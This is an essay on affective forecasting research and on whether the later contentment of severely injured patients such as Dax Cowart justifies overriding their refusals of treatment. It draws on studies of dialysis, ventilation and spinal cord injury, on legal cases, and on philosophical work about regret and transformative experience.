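A sighted person who imagines going blind tends to think about the blindness and leave out the meals, money worries and conversations that would still fill much of the day. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) call this focalism, and other researchers call it the focusing illusion. It is one cause of the impact bias, the tendency to overestimate one's future feelings.

In the best-known experiment on focalism, college football fans overestimated how much their team's next win or loss would affect their happiness. According to *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012), this was partly because they expected to think about the game more than they later did. Fans who first wrote down in detail how they would spend the days after the game, including classes and meals, made more moderate forecasts, though these were still too extreme.

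Other concerns soon displace a lost game, but a blind man has to deal with his blindness throughout the day. In 2001 the physician Peter Ubel and his colleagues tested whether healthy people underestimate life with a chronic illness because they focus on the illness and overlook the rest of life. Prompting people to think about the rest of life did not raise their estimates, and Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, cite the work as evidence against the focusing explanation. In 2005 Ubel's group instead asked people to recall an upsetting experience and consider how their feelings about it had changed, and their estimates of life with a disability rose. Outsiders therefore seem to underestimate life with a disability mainly because they forget that feelings change.

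### Overlooking the ability to cope

People often make bad news easier to bear by reinterpreting it. Someone who fails to get a job may decide that the interviewer was a fool or that the work would have been dull. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) called these habits the "psychological immune system" and argued that people barely notice it working, so they overlook it when predicting how they will feel.

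Gilbert and colleagues ran six studies, on break-ups, denial of tenure, an election defeat, unflattering personality feedback, a report of a child's death, and rejection by an employer. Levine and colleagues later calculated that people overestimated their reactions by between 0.46 and 1.06 standard deviations in five of the studies, with essentially no overestimate for break-ups.

Focusing could also produce errors like these, but the employer study helps to separate the two causes. Some applicants were rejected by a single interviewer, whose decision was easy to dismiss as unfair, and others by a panel, whose decision was harder to explain away. Those who could blame one interviewer felt better within minutes. People who only predicted their reactions expected to feel equally bad either way, so they did not foresee how much an excuse would help.

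None of the six studies involved an injury. The panel studies of disability found the least recovery among people with severe and lasting disabilities, although Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) lists a finding that intense feelings fade faster than mild ones, which might suggest that people cope better with catastrophes. Coping may explain why most disabled people are less miserable than outsiders expect, but it does not restore everyone to their earlier level of well-being.

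### A week of moods on dialysis

In a 1978 study, dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39. The ratings alone could not show whether healthy people underestimated life on dialysis or patients exaggerated how well they were doing.

Riis and colleagues tried to find out by recording people's moods as they happened. They recruited 49 patients with kidney failure who were on dialysis, having their blood filtered by a machine for about three hours, three times a week. They matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a palmtop computer that beeped at random, about every 90 minutes or two hours. At each beep, they rated the mood they had just been in from −2 (very unpleasant) to +2 (very pleasant). Before and after the week, they also estimated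 their moods, and both groups imagined life on dialysis.

| Average mood, from −2 to +2 | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Typical week, estimated beforehand | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| The same week, recalled afterwards | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagined life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined life without kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

The dialysis patients' moods were only slightly worse than the healthy people's, and the difference was not statistically significant. Healthy people expected their average mood on dialysis to be unpleasant, but the patients were usually in a pleasant mood. The patients' estimates of their own moods closely matched what they had recorded, so they were not exaggerating. Healthy people underrated their own moods by about 0.2 points, but this could explain at most about a fifth of their error about dialysis.

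The patients thought they would have been much happier if they had never been ill. Riis and colleagues took this to mean that patients do not notice how far they have adapted. That may be right, but nobody had measured these patients' moods before they became ill. Some may have been unusually cheerful before their illness and less happy since, which would fit the lasting losses in the panel studies.

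Only 35 per cent of the eligible patients agreed to take part, but those who declined and answered a short questionnaire reported a similar average mood. The results are harder to apply to Cowart because Riis and colleagues excluded blind patients. The patients they studied were also in little more pain than the healthy group and had been on dialysis for more than three years on average. The study is good evidence that healthy people misjudge an established illness, but it did not test what patients expect in the first weeks.

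### Predicting from a hospital bed

The economist George Loewenstein, who worked on the dialysis study, had proposed an explanation that seems to fit new patients better. He argued that people overestimate how much their future tastes will resemble their present ones, an error called projection bias. A related idea, the hot/cold empathy gap, is that people in pain or fear struggle to imagine being calm, and vice versa.

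If this is right, Cowart's agony may have made it almost impossible for him to imagine being content later. But the same empathy gap would lead a doctor who is not in pain to underestimate that agony. The passage of time would have the same effect, as Cowart found. The empathy gap is therefore a reason to doubt the judgment of the people assessing a refusal of treatment, as well as the patient's.

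Weckwerth and colleagues' study of patients on ventilators gave some support to the idea that present suffering dominates patients' expectations, but the researchers did not check whether those expectations came true. Present feelings can be a useful guide to later ones. Dore et al. (2016) found that people could predict their later feelings about the September 11 attacks very accurately, partly by drawing on their feelings at the time.

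In *After Adversity Strikes* (2011), Peeters, Smith and colleagues tested new patients' forecasts directly, which no earlier study they knew of had done. They surveyed people who had lost a limb, on average 45 days after the operation, and asked them to predict how they would feel three months later. The patients' average well-being score was 56.2, and they expected it to rise to 63.4. Three months later, the average was 56.1.

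A second group had just had a colostomy, an operation that brings the bowel to an opening in the abdomen, where it empties into a bag. Within a week of leaving hospital, these patients predicted that their well-being would rise by about ten points over the next month. It rose by about four, though they later remembered a rise of about nine.

These patients made the opposite mistake from outsiders, because they expected to improve more than they did. The results count against the idea that new patients generally expect endless misery because they are miserable now, but they are only weak evidence about someone in Cowart's position. All the patients had gone home, and Peeters and colleagues had complete data on well-being from only 32 of the amputees. Some others had died, dropped out or needed further amputations. The few who had lost a limb from a sudden cause, such as an accident, expected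 almost no change, from 57.7 to 59.6. A three-month forecast is also much narrower than a judgement about the rest of one's life, since a patient can expect to feel better in three months and still think that his life is ruined.

As Burt suspected, Cowart's pessimism may therefore have come more from beliefs about disability he held before the explosion than from being newly injured. His pain could have made those beliefs harder to question.

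### Waiting for a cure

Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Happily Hopeless*, found evidence that the prospect of a cure, which a doctor might offer to relieve a new patient's despair, can make it harder to adapt. They followed 71 people with a new colostomy or a similar operation on the small bowel. Surgeons might later be able to reverse the operation for 41 of them, but not for the other 30. The patients rated their lives one week, one month and six months after leaving hospital.

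At first, those with a reversible operation were slightly more satisfied. Their satisfaction then fell from 4.44 to 3.95 on a seven-point scale, while the permanent group's rose from 4.06 to 4.52. On a second scale, from the worst possible life (0) to the best (10), the reversible group fell from 5.80 to 5.29 and the permanent group rose from 5.57 to 6.89. The reversible group's declines could have been due to chance, but the permanent group's gains were statistically significant. Bothersome symptoms did not explain the difference.

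Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons. People may put off the painful work of accepting a loss if they might get back what they lost. They may find it harder to make sense of a situation that could still change, or they may keep comparing their present life with the better one they are waiting for.

The result is less secure than it looks. Sixteen patients reported during the study that surgeons had reversed their operation, and Smith and colleagues left out their later ratings. The reversible group at six months therefore included only people still waiting for a reversal. Some of them may have been unhappy because of delays or complications rather than because hope had stopped them adapting. Only 33 people gave ratings at both the beginning and the end.

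Peeters and colleagues probably drew on the same patients, since both teams approached 107 people after colostomy surgery at the University of Michigan. They used a broader measure of well-being that included mood and found no clear difference between patients with permanent and temporary colostomies. Hope may affect only how people judge their lives as a whole, or the apparent effect may be a chance result in a small sample.

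Other evidence is mixed. In the survey of spinal cord injuries that Weckwerth and colleagues cite, more hopeful people were more satisfied, although being satisfied may make it easier to hope. Peeters and colleagues mention research in which patients waiting for a kidney transplant expected it to improve their well-being more than it did. Hope of a cure may therefore help some people while they wait but leave them disappointed when the cure comes.

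If Smith and colleagues are right, doctors should be wary of offering vague hope of recovering something that is permanently lost. They suggest that doctors rethink how they deliver a prognosis, not that surgeons make reversible operations permanent. A doctor could have told Cowart plainly that he would stay blind and still given him realistic hope of walking and of an end to the pain. Certainty alone would not have ended his misery, which lasted for years after the staff told him that he would live.

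### How much of the error comes from the question?

Some of the apparent error in people's predictions of their feelings may come from how researchers ask the questions. In a typical study, people imagine an event, such as their candidate losing an election, and predict how happy they will be "in general" a few days later. After the event, they report how happy they are in general, and the researchers don't mention the election. Levine and colleagues suspected that people take the first question to mean "How will you feel about the election?" If so, they predict their feelings about the election but later report their overall happiness.

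Levine and colleagues tested this with 394 students before and after the 2008 American presidential election. John McCain's supporters predicted that they would be very unhappy if Barack Obama won. Those who were later asked how happy they were in general reported being much happier than they had predicted, by 1.44 standard deviations. Those who were asked how happy they were about Obama's victory had predicted their answers almost exactly. In a separate test, at least three-quarters of the students who answered the general question said they had understood it as a question about the election.

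The researchers reduced the error by making the question clearer. Students who got a lower exam grade than they expected had underestimated their later happiness by 1.94 points on a nine-point scale. The error was only 0.63 points when two extra questions had first separated their feelings about the grade from their overall mood. Levine and colleagues then combined 84 earlier studies with 9,870 participants. People overestimated their reactions by 0.80 standard deviations when they reported their general feelings after a delay, but by only 0.37 when they reported their feelings about the event itself.

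Wilson and Gilbert objected strongly in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). They accused Levine and colleagues of leaving out studies that contradicted them, misclassifying others, miscoding some, and averaging together conditions meant to have opposite effects. When they removed conditions designed to reduce the bias, the figure of 0.37 rose to 0.53. They also thought that focusing could explain the experimental results, because a person who expects an event to dominate his life will read a general question as one about that event.

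Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) replied in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the disputed 0.37 was based on only seven studies. They also reported that the students who cared most about the election were no more likely to misread the question. They then repeated Gilbert's study of the child's death, using a nine-point scale of how bad people felt. People who had seen only a summary predicted a score of 4.92. Those who read the whole article averaged 4.33 if they were asked immediately afterwards, which was not significantly different from the prediction, but only 2.93 if they first watched a neutral two-minute video. People predicted the first reaction roughly correctly but underestimated how quickly it would fade.

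Later work has not settled the dispute. In the 2022 paper *Be optimistic or be cautious*, 96 people predicted how they would feel if someone accepted or rejected their offer to divide something, and they overestimated both reactions by a little under half a standard deviation. A 2023 pilot study of forecasting biases in virtual reality also found that people predicted stronger emotions than they felt. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (2024) cites studies in which people overestimated, underestimated or correctly predicted their feelings, and calls it too simple to say that people generally mispredict them. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, a 2022 meta-analysis, found no systematic difference in how accurately people predicted their feelings about life-changing experiences and other ones. That gives some reason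 to apply the research to major events, but the meta-analysis covered mostly milder experiences, so it is weak evidence about severe burns.

Misreading the question probably explains little of the error about dialysis. Riis and colleagues asked healthy people to divide a typical week on dialysis among five levels of mood, a task that is hard to mistake for a question about how they would feel when thinking about their kidneys. The healthy people still underestimated the patients' moods by 1.7 standard deviations, about twice the average error that Levine and colleagues found for general questions.

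Their distinction also helps explain Cowart's forecast. In 1974 he may have known quite well how he would feel whenever he thought about his lost sight. He could still have been wrong about how often he would think about it once he was trying cases and going out dancing, and about how he would feel the rest of the time.

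## How often do people who ask to die after an injury later want to live?

Many severely disabled people value their lives, but most of those surveyed never asked to die, so their answers are only indirect evidence about people who did. In *Physician Paternalism and Severe Disability*, Kirschner (2015), a rehabilitation doctor, discusses a fictional former Navy SEAL with a spinal cord injury who wants to refuse dialysis and die. She would tell him that many disabled people doubt at first that life will be worth living, but that most come to find it is. She may well be right, but she cites Albrecht and Devlieger, who asked disabled people how good their lives were and did not follow anyone who had begun by wanting to die.

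The most relevant studies suggest that many survivors come to want to live, but they can't provide a reliable percentage. That would require researchers to record everyone who asks to die soon after an injury and question them again years later, which none of these studies did.

### Ventilated patients in Southport

*Ventilation or dignified death for patients with high tetraplegia* (Gardner, Theocleous and colleagues, 1985) reviewed all 37 patients with tetraplegia (also called quadriplegia), or paralysis of all four limbs, who had needed a ventilator at a spinal injuries centre in Southport, England, between 1968 and 1984. Many doctors at the time thought such patients would be better off dead, and Gardner and colleagues wanted to know whether the patients agreed. Sixteen had died. Gardner interviewed the other 21 between one and fifteen years after their injuries, usually at home, and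 asked them to give reasons for each answer.

| What Gardner asked | Yes | Undecided | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are you glad that you are alive? | 13 | 7 | 1 |
| If you needed temporary ventilation again, would you prefer to be allowed to die? | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| Would your family have been better off if you had been allowed to die? | 5 | 1 | 15 |
| Should the doctor alone decide about ventilation? | 4 | 2 | 15 |

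Only 62 per cent said they were glad to be alive, yet 86 per cent would want the ventilator again. Six of the seven who were undecided about whether they were glad to be alive were sure they would want it. The ventilator question concerned only a further, temporary spell on a ventilator, after which the patient would presumably return to the life he already had. Gardner did not ask whether patients would go through the original injury and hospital stay again to reach that life, a question closer to the one Cowart asked himself several times a year.

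Gardner and colleagues write, from clinical experience rather than from the interviews, that some patients asked to die soon after ventilation had started. These requests expressed unhappiness, uncertainty and suffering more often than a positive wish for death, and all of these patients later said they were glad to be alive.

They don't report how many patients had asked to die, so "every case" may mean only a few. If five had asked, there would be about a one in twenty chance that all five became glad, even if only 55 per cent of all such patients eventually did. "Every case" can also include only people who lived long enough to change their minds, and 16 of the 37 patients had died.

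The interviewer was one of the centre's own doctors, so some patients may have wanted to seem grateful. Eight of the 21 still did not say they were glad to be alive, which suggests that many felt free to be frank. A more serious limitation is that all the patients had needed a ventilator only for a time and went home without one, so their answers are weak evidence about people who will need one for life.

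Other evidence about early requests is mostly argument or what clinicians remember. In 1993 Patterson and colleagues wrote about patients who question life support early after a spinal cord injury. According to Gerhart and Corbet's *Uninformed Consent* (1995), Patterson's group doubted that informed consent was possible at that stage. They thought a patient first had to show that he understood what long-term rehabilitation could offer, and they wanted staff to tell him gradually about marriage, work, depression and the quality of life that others report. This argument about what patients need to know is not evidence of how many change their minds once they know it.

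The bioethicist Arthur Caplan told CBS News that he had seen people arrive at hospital after burns or car crashes asking to die, then change their minds as they adapted. The Southport doctors had a similar experience, but both accounts have the same weakness, because no one can know whether patients who died as they had asked would have adapted.

### Would patients choose the treatment again?

Two studies of people on ventilators because of illness examined a question closer to Cowart's, with very different results. In Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues' *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life* (2019), 17 of 19 locked-in patients said they would again choose a feeding tube and a ventilator connected through the windpipe. The other two were using a less invasive kind of ventilator and had already decided against those treatments.

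Some of these patients had planned the treatment in advance and others had not. The two groups did not differ in depression, quality of life or the wish for a hastened death. People may therefore come to accept treatment they did not plan. However, the groups were too small to rule out a real difference, and not planning a treatment is very different from opposing it.

*Quality of life and life satisfaction are severely impaired* describes 25 people with lung or neuromuscular disease who still needed a ventilator after intensive care because attempts to wean them off it had failed. Eight regretted the tracheostomy, the opening in the windpipe through which the ventilator supplied air. They also had lower psychological well-being, with an average score of 34, compared with 55 for those without regrets.

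At Southport, by contrast, only one patient in 21 would have preferred to die rather than have more ventilation. This may be partly because the Southport survivors no longer needed the machine. The patients also had different diseases and were asked different questions. Still, a doctor who quoted the Southport figure to someone facing permanent ventilation would probably be too optimistic.

### The people nobody can interview

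Every study of this kind has survivorship bias, and a made-up example shows how much this can matter.

Suppose 100 people ask to die after an injury. Years later, researchers interview 60 of them, and 54 say they are glad to be alive. That is 90 per cent of the people interviewed, but it leaves out the other 40 who asked to die. Some of them died of their injuries, some died because doctors did as they asked, and others moved away or would not talk to researchers.

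If all 100 people had survived, between 54 and 94 per cent of them would have been glad. The share is 54 per cent if none of the missing 40 would have been glad, and 94 per cent if all of them would have been. It is 90 per cent only if 36 of the 40 would have been glad. Better interviews with the same 60 people would not narrow this range, because its width equals the share of the group that is missing.

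Whether the missing people were the most determined to die, which would put the true figure near the bottom, depends on how hospitals treat requests. If a hospital waits a year before it stops treatment, the patients who die at their own request will mostly be those who kept asking. If it stops treatment on the first day, they will also include people who would have changed their minds within weeks.

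The same reasoning applies to the 37 Southport patients. Thirteen were alive and glad of it, and 16 were dead, so the share who would have been glad if all had survived lies between 35 and 78 per cent. The deaths may have had little to do with what patients wanted, since several followed poor treatment at other hospitals before transfer. In that case the dead might have answered much as the survivors did, though the two groups differed somewhat because older patients did worse. Gerhart and Corbet describe the study as a survey of 37 survivors, which hides the 16 deaths.

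Surveys of life after spinal cord injury can still miss many people today, because people who die after life support is withdrawn cannot take part. According to *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-supporting treatment in cervical spinal cord injury*, North American trauma centres treated 5,070 adults with complete spinal cord injuries in the neck between 2017 and 2020, and withdrew life support from 960 of them (18.9 per cent). The figure does not show how many of the 960 had asked for this themselves.

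### Glad to be alive, but not to have been treated

Even if researchers could reach everyone, the result would depend on what they asked. Cowart was glad to be alive but still thought his doctors had been wrong to treat him against his will.

Suppose 14 of the 54 contented people in the example agreed with Cowart that doctors should not have treated them against their will, and the six who were not glad to be alive thought the same. Then only 40 of the 60 people interviewed, or 67 per cent, would approve of what the doctors did, though 90 per cent were glad to be alive. Among all 100, the possible range for approval would fall to between 40 and 80 per cent. A doctor could truthfully tell a new patient that nine in ten of those interviewed were glad to be alive, but the patient would be badly misled if he took this to mean that nine in ten were glad that doctors had ignored their wishes.

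Gardner's second question comes closer to measuring approval, but wanting a treatment in future is different from approving of having had it forced on you. Andrea Rubin and the six burn survivors Brewster interviewed did approve of what others had decided for them, but Rubin was unconscious at the time, and the six had not clearly refused anything.

### McAfee, Bouvia, Ms B and Bowers

Individual cases show more clearly than the surveys what people were asking for and why some of them lived on, but they can't be used to calculate a percentage. The best-known cases differ widely in timing.

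| Person | Cause of disability | When they asked | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larry McAfee | Motorcycle accident in 1985 | In court in 1989, after four years | Won, then chose to live |
| Elizabeth Bouvia | Cerebral palsy | In court from 1983 | Won in 1986; still alive in 1993, but not glad of it |
| Ms B | Bleeding in the spinal cord in February 2001 | From the first weeks, for about a year | Won; died in April 2002 |
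| Tim Bowers | Fall from a tree in 2013 | Within about a day | Died hours later |

McAfee, a keen sportsman, was paralysed from the neck down and could not breathe without a ventilator. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Quadriplegic Receives OK to End His Life*, seven relatives and friends testified that he had repeatedly told them he would rather die than go on as he was. The judge ruled that he could have the ventilator modified so he could turn it off himself. Georgia's Supreme Court unanimously upheld his right to turn it off. The Los Angeles Times' *Quadriplegic Gains Right to End His Life* reported that he planned to do so after the holidays.

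McAfee had wanted to die but decided to live. Gerhart and Corbet credit the many ideas he received from people who had lived with similar injuries for years, along with offers of practical help. According to the disability magazine Ragged Edge, reporters who later talked with him at length learned that he had wanted to die because the state of Georgia would not let him live outside a hospital or nursing home.

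Ragged Edge also describes him as newly injured and suggests that he reconsidered because the courts took so long. But according to newspaper reports, his accident had happened four years earlier, and he still meant to turn off the ventilator when the final ruling came. The prospect of a different life apparently changed his mind.

Bouvia also won and lived on, but she did not change her mind in the same way. Her disability came from cerebral palsy, not an injury, and she went to court to stop a hospital from force-feeding her. The Los Angeles Times' *No Longer Plans to Starve, Bouvia Says* (February 1986) reported that she no longer meant to starve herself but still wanted to die. Deseret News' *Woman won right to die but stays alive* (1993) dates her change of plan to just after she won her appeal in April 1986. She had realised that starving would take several painful weeks, and both reports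 agree that she had not come to want to live.

In 1993 continuous morphine was controlling Bouvia's pain, and she was resigned to her life. "Unfortunately," she said, she was sure she could live for a long time. Counting survival as a change of mind would group her with McAfee, though they felt very differently about being alive.

Ms B, whose name an English court kept secret, was a 42-year-old social work manager when bleeding in her spinal cord paralysed her from the neck down. About eleven days later she told doctors that she did not want ventilation. After an operation in March 2001 restored little movement, she asked them to turn the ventilator off. Two psychiatrists found that she had the capacity to decide, but changed their reports just as the hospital was preparing for her death. In August another psychiatrist found her competent and the hospital accepted this, but her doctors could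 not bring themselves to turn off the ventilator.

Her case shows how easily relief or cooperation can be mistaken for a change of mind. In April two doctors recorded that she was relieved the ventilator was still on, and in May she agreed to try rehabilitation and seemed cheerful. She later explained that she had been relieved not to have to say goodbye to her friends and family yet, and that this was not the same as being glad to be alive. She had agreed to rehabilitation only while the hospital would not let her decide for herself. A survey that spring might have counted her among those who had changed their minds.

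The hospital argued in court that Ms B could not give a properly informed refusal until she had experienced rehabilitation. Its witness, a spinal surgeon called Mr G in the judgment, relied partly on the Southport study. He said that several patients who had wanted to die in the acute phase were later grateful that doctors had ignored their wishes. He thought Ms B would need up to two years of rehabilitation and life outside hospital to reach an informed opinion. But he accepted that none of the Southport patients had gone home on a ventilator, whereas she had less than a 1 per cent chance of ever breathing without one.

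In *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust*, Butler-Sloss (2002) rejected the argument. She thought Mr G's advice was probably excellent for most paralysed patients, but that people often have to make grave decisions without having experienced the consequences. Under his rule, a patient who had never been to a rehabilitation unit could not refuse to go to one. The judge found that Ms B had been competent since August and that the hospital trust had treated her unlawfully since then. She told Ms B she was free to reconsider. Ms B moved to another hospital, where doctors stopped the ventilator, and she died five weeks after the judgment.

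Nobody can know whether rehabilitation would have changed her mind. She had researched it online and accepted that it would improve her life, but not by enough. She wanted physical recovery, which it could not give her. She said she would have tried it six months earlier, but that no place had been available then. She also said that once in a rehabilitation unit, she might find it very hard to have the ventilator stopped. If the hospital had promised to respect her decision afterwards, she might have agreed to try it, and everyone would then have learned more about what she wanted.

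Bowers had far less time. He was 32, recently married and about to become a father when he fell 16 feet from a tree while hunting and crushed three vertebrae in his neck. According to CBS News' *Paralyzed hunter chooses to be taken off life support*, his family asked doctors to wake him from sedation so he could decide for himself. His sister, an intensive care nurse, asked whether he wanted this, and he shook his head. He also refused to have the breathing tube put back if he struggled without it. Doctors repeated the questions, got the same answers and removed the tube. He died about five hours later, the day after his fall.

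Kelly (2013), in *New Disability and the Rush to Judgment*, objected on behalf of Not Dead Yet, an American disability rights group. Kelly has almost the same injury as Bowers. He said that a reliable prognosis takes time, and that weeks or months on a ventilator were typical at his own rehabilitation hospital. The Southport results partly support him, because all the survivors eventually breathed without a ventilator, though eight other patients died while still on one. In Kelly's view, doctors made Bowers falsely certain that his future would be miserable, and nobody told him how people adapt.

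Bowers had told his wife before the accident that he never wanted to spend his life in a wheelchair. Caplan, who would have preferred to give him more time, found this consistency reassuring. Tobin (2013), then president of the United Spinal Association, gives a reason for caution in *Giving My Uninformed Consent to Die*. He had also thought he would not want to live as a quadriplegic, but when he broke his neck in the surf in 1993, he found he wanted to live. Afterwards, feeling that he was a burden on his pregnant wife, he might have accepted an offer to let him die. Twenty years later, he was glad nobody had made one.

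Tobin's wishes changed at least twice, and neither his earlier opinion nor his despair in hospital predicted how he would feel later. But Kelly and Tobin are survivors who value their lives. Nobody in Bowers's position who would have stayed miserable was there to disagree with them.

### When a change of mind is more likely

An early request to die is better evidence of how much a patient is suffering now than of how he will judge his life in five years. Sometimes it is unclear whether the patient is asking to die. The Hastings Center's *Temporizing after Spinal Cord Injury* describes a newly paralysed man of 22 who wanted his breathing tube out. His doctors could not tell whether he wished to die or was just uncomfortable and agitated.

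People are more likely to change their minds if their suffering can be treated. A psychiatrist in Ms B's case said that in his experience, patients who wanted to die while breathless or in pain changed their minds once doctors had treated the acute problem. Cowart thought that good pain relief and more professional help might have persuaded him to accept treatment. Being unable to speak may be another treatable cause of despair. Weckwerth and colleagues studied ventilated patients with spinal cord injuries, and 79 per cent of them thought the eye-tracking device that let them communicate would improve their quality of life. But relief does not always restore the wish to live, and Bouvia was resigned even after morphine had controlled her pain.

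Living conditions seem to matter at least as much, and they can change a person's mind in either direction. McAfee chose life after people offered him help. Kenneth Bergstedt, paralysed at ten, lived on a ventilator for more than twenty years before he asked a Nevada court to let him die. His mother was dead, his father was dying, and he was afraid of what would happen without them. Gerhart and Corbet report that the judges wanted to be sure he knew what other care was available, but he died before they ruled. Ms B told Mr G that she had no supportive family and might end up alone with carers or in a nursing home.

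Family support can weaken over time. In Southport, all the wives were in favour of the ventilator at first, but four of the six young wives with small children eventually thought that both they and their husbands would have been better off without it. A doctor who predicts that a patient will be glad to be alive is therefore also predicting that someone will keep looking after him.

A wish to die that has lasted a long time is less likely to change, since it is not a passing reaction to shock, but its persistence is weaker evidence if the patient's circumstances have not changed. McAfee had wanted to die for years while he had no acceptable place to live. Cowart refused treatment for most of fourteen months in severe pain and was later happy. Ms B kept to her decision for a year but spent nearly all of it in intensive care. A refusal is stronger evidence if it lasts after the patient has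 had good pain relief, met people with similar injuries and received a realistic offer of a home. Gerhart and Corbet, who strongly criticise hasty decisions, accept that death may be the best choice for some newly injured people and that experience would not change this.

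## Does later contentment show that the refusal should have been overridden?

Suppose a doctor could be certain that a patient who asks to die will one day be glad to be alive. The doctor would still need an argument for treating him by force. Applied to Cowart, the usual argument is:

1. If the doctors treated Cowart, he would later be glad to be alive.
2. If a person will later be glad of something, it is good for him.
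3. If a treatment will do a person enough good, doctors may force it on him.

Cowart did become glad to be alive. If his gladness showed that the treatment greatly benefited him, and if a large benefit gave others the right to use force, the treatment would be justified whatever he thought of it. But gladness is an unreliable guide to what is good for a person, and it is not obvious that a large benefit gives anyone the right to use force.

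### Would he be glad to be alive?

Nobody disputes that Cowart came to enjoy his life, but in 1974 his doctors could only guess that he would. Even now, no study can show what share of patients who ask to die after an injury are later glad to be alive.

Cowart tried twice to kill himself after he left hospital, and he might easily never have become content. If he had died, the doctors would have given the same treatment for the same reasons, but it would have brought him only pain and several years of misery. If later contentment is what justifies forced treatment, then whether the Galveston doctors acted rightly in 1974 depended partly on whether White would help Cowart sleep in 1980.

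A defender of the doctors can reply that they needed only a reasonable expectation that Cowart would be glad. That is more plausible, but the justification then depends on how good the doctors' evidence was at the time, not on his actual contentment.

### Gladness and what is good for a person

People often decide what to do by asking what they will later be glad they did. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) gives the example of choosing between seeing a film and working on a paper. She realises she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should work. She uses "glad" to mean preferring what happened to what would otherwise have happened, which is different from feeling happy.

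The same reasoning can support bad decisions. A 14-year-old girl considering having a baby can predict that she would love the child and be glad she had it. Harman thinks she should still wait until she is older. The parents of a deaf baby can predict that if they decide against a cochlear implant, they will love the deaf adult their child becomes and will not wish him different. Harman thinks they should choose the implant, though she knows many deaf people disagree. In both examples the later gladness is reasonable because it comes from love, not from a mistake.

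Harman traces the error to the tempting principle that if I reasonably expect to reasonably prefer something later, and to be no worse informed and no worse a judge then, I should prefer it now. A similar principle may hold for beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth and the truth about a given matter stays the same. But what it is reasonable to prefer changes as people come to love different people, and unlike the mother, the girl who is still deciding has no child to love.

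Harman still thinks later gladness is usually a good sign that a choice was right. It isn't a good sign when the gladness is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, comes from attachment to someone, or arises because one can't identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

Cowart's gladness came partly from attachments he had not yet formed in 1974, to his later wife and to the career he loved. But Harman's examples compare two lives that could both go well, whereas Cowart's alternative was to die in his twenties. These attachments were also a large part of what made his life good. His contentment is therefore strong evidence that his later life was good for him, but much weaker evidence that it was worth the treatment he first had to go through.

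Harman's discussion of past pain helps to explain the difference. She borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wakes in hospital on Sunday and cannot remember the day before. Either he had a very painful operation on Saturday, or he will have a less painful one later on Sunday. He will hope that he had the operation on Saturday, because then it is over. But if he had chosen on Thursday, he would have picked the less painful operation. Harman thinks both preferences can be reasonable.

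Cowart could be glad to be alive once his treatment was over, but a new patient still has the pain of treatment ahead of him. When Cowart imagined facing the accident again, he did not want the treatment.

Wallace (2016), in *Précis of The View from Here*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering regret. He defines full regret as preferring that the past had gone differently, strongly enough that one would change it if one could. People who are deeply attached to a person or a project cannot fully regret its existence, and Wallace argues that they also cannot consistently regret whatever had to happen for it to exist. A young mother who is deeply attached to her child cannot regret conceiving the child, but this does not make her decision right.

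Wallace admits that this has disturbing implications. Many people alive today would never have been born without some war or atrocity that brought their ancestors together. If they love their children, they may be committed to preferring a past that included it. Nobody would conclude from this that the atrocity was right, so something can be terribly wrong even if a person is unable to regret it.

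Cowart is a difficult case for Wallace because he loved a life he could not have had without the treatment, yet said he would refuse it again. He may have meant that he would refuse if he had the pain ahead of him again, not that he wished he had died in 1974. It is also possible that better pain relief might have persuaded him to accept treatment without force. If so, he could be attached to the life that followed and still regret that the doctors had forced him.

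### Whose values decide?

Cowart's values changed after the explosion, which makes it harder to say what was good for him. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Having a child is one of her main examples, and losing one's sight as an adult might be another. A person facing such a change cannot simply choose the option that best fits his values, because his values will depend on which option he takes. Paul suggests that he can instead ask whether he wants to discover what the new life would be like. If a doctor forces the new life on him, the doctor has made that decision for him.

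Other people's experience may help a burn patient decide about treatment. In a later paper, *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015), Harman argues that a woman can rationally decide whether to become a mother by relying on what mothers tell her about its value. She considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are glad their children exist. A burn patient should be similarly careful about what survivors tell him. Asking what their days are like and whether they would go through the treatment again would help him more than asking whether they are glad to be alive.

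If people's later values always determined whether an intervention was right, any intervention that reliably led people to approve of it would be justified. Harman imagines someone who enjoys being lazy and challenging authority, but knows that the Army Reserves would teach her to value toughness and obedience. Harman doesn't think this gives the person a good reason to join. It would be an even worse reason for an officer to conscript her.

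Treating earlier values as decisive would also be a mistake, because people often learn from experience that they cared about the wrong things. Cowart learned that he could value life as a blind man. But the choice between his earlier and later values hardly matters to whether doctors should have forced treatment on him, because he objected to it both as a patient in 1974 and as a lawyer in 1996.

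### Can adaptation make contentment unreliable?

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster argued that people often stop wanting what they cannot have, without realising why their wishes have changed. Contentment that arises this way is poor evidence about what is good for them. If a man says that sight is overrated only because he has lost his own, a doctor should not tell a new patient, on the strength of his opinion, that blindness is a small loss.

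Cowart seems to have become content without deceiving himself about the value of what he had lost. His obituary's remark that trial work was the closest he could get to flying suggests that he still thought flying was wonderful. The contented dialysis patients in Riis and colleagues' study likewise thought they would have been happier if they had never been ill.

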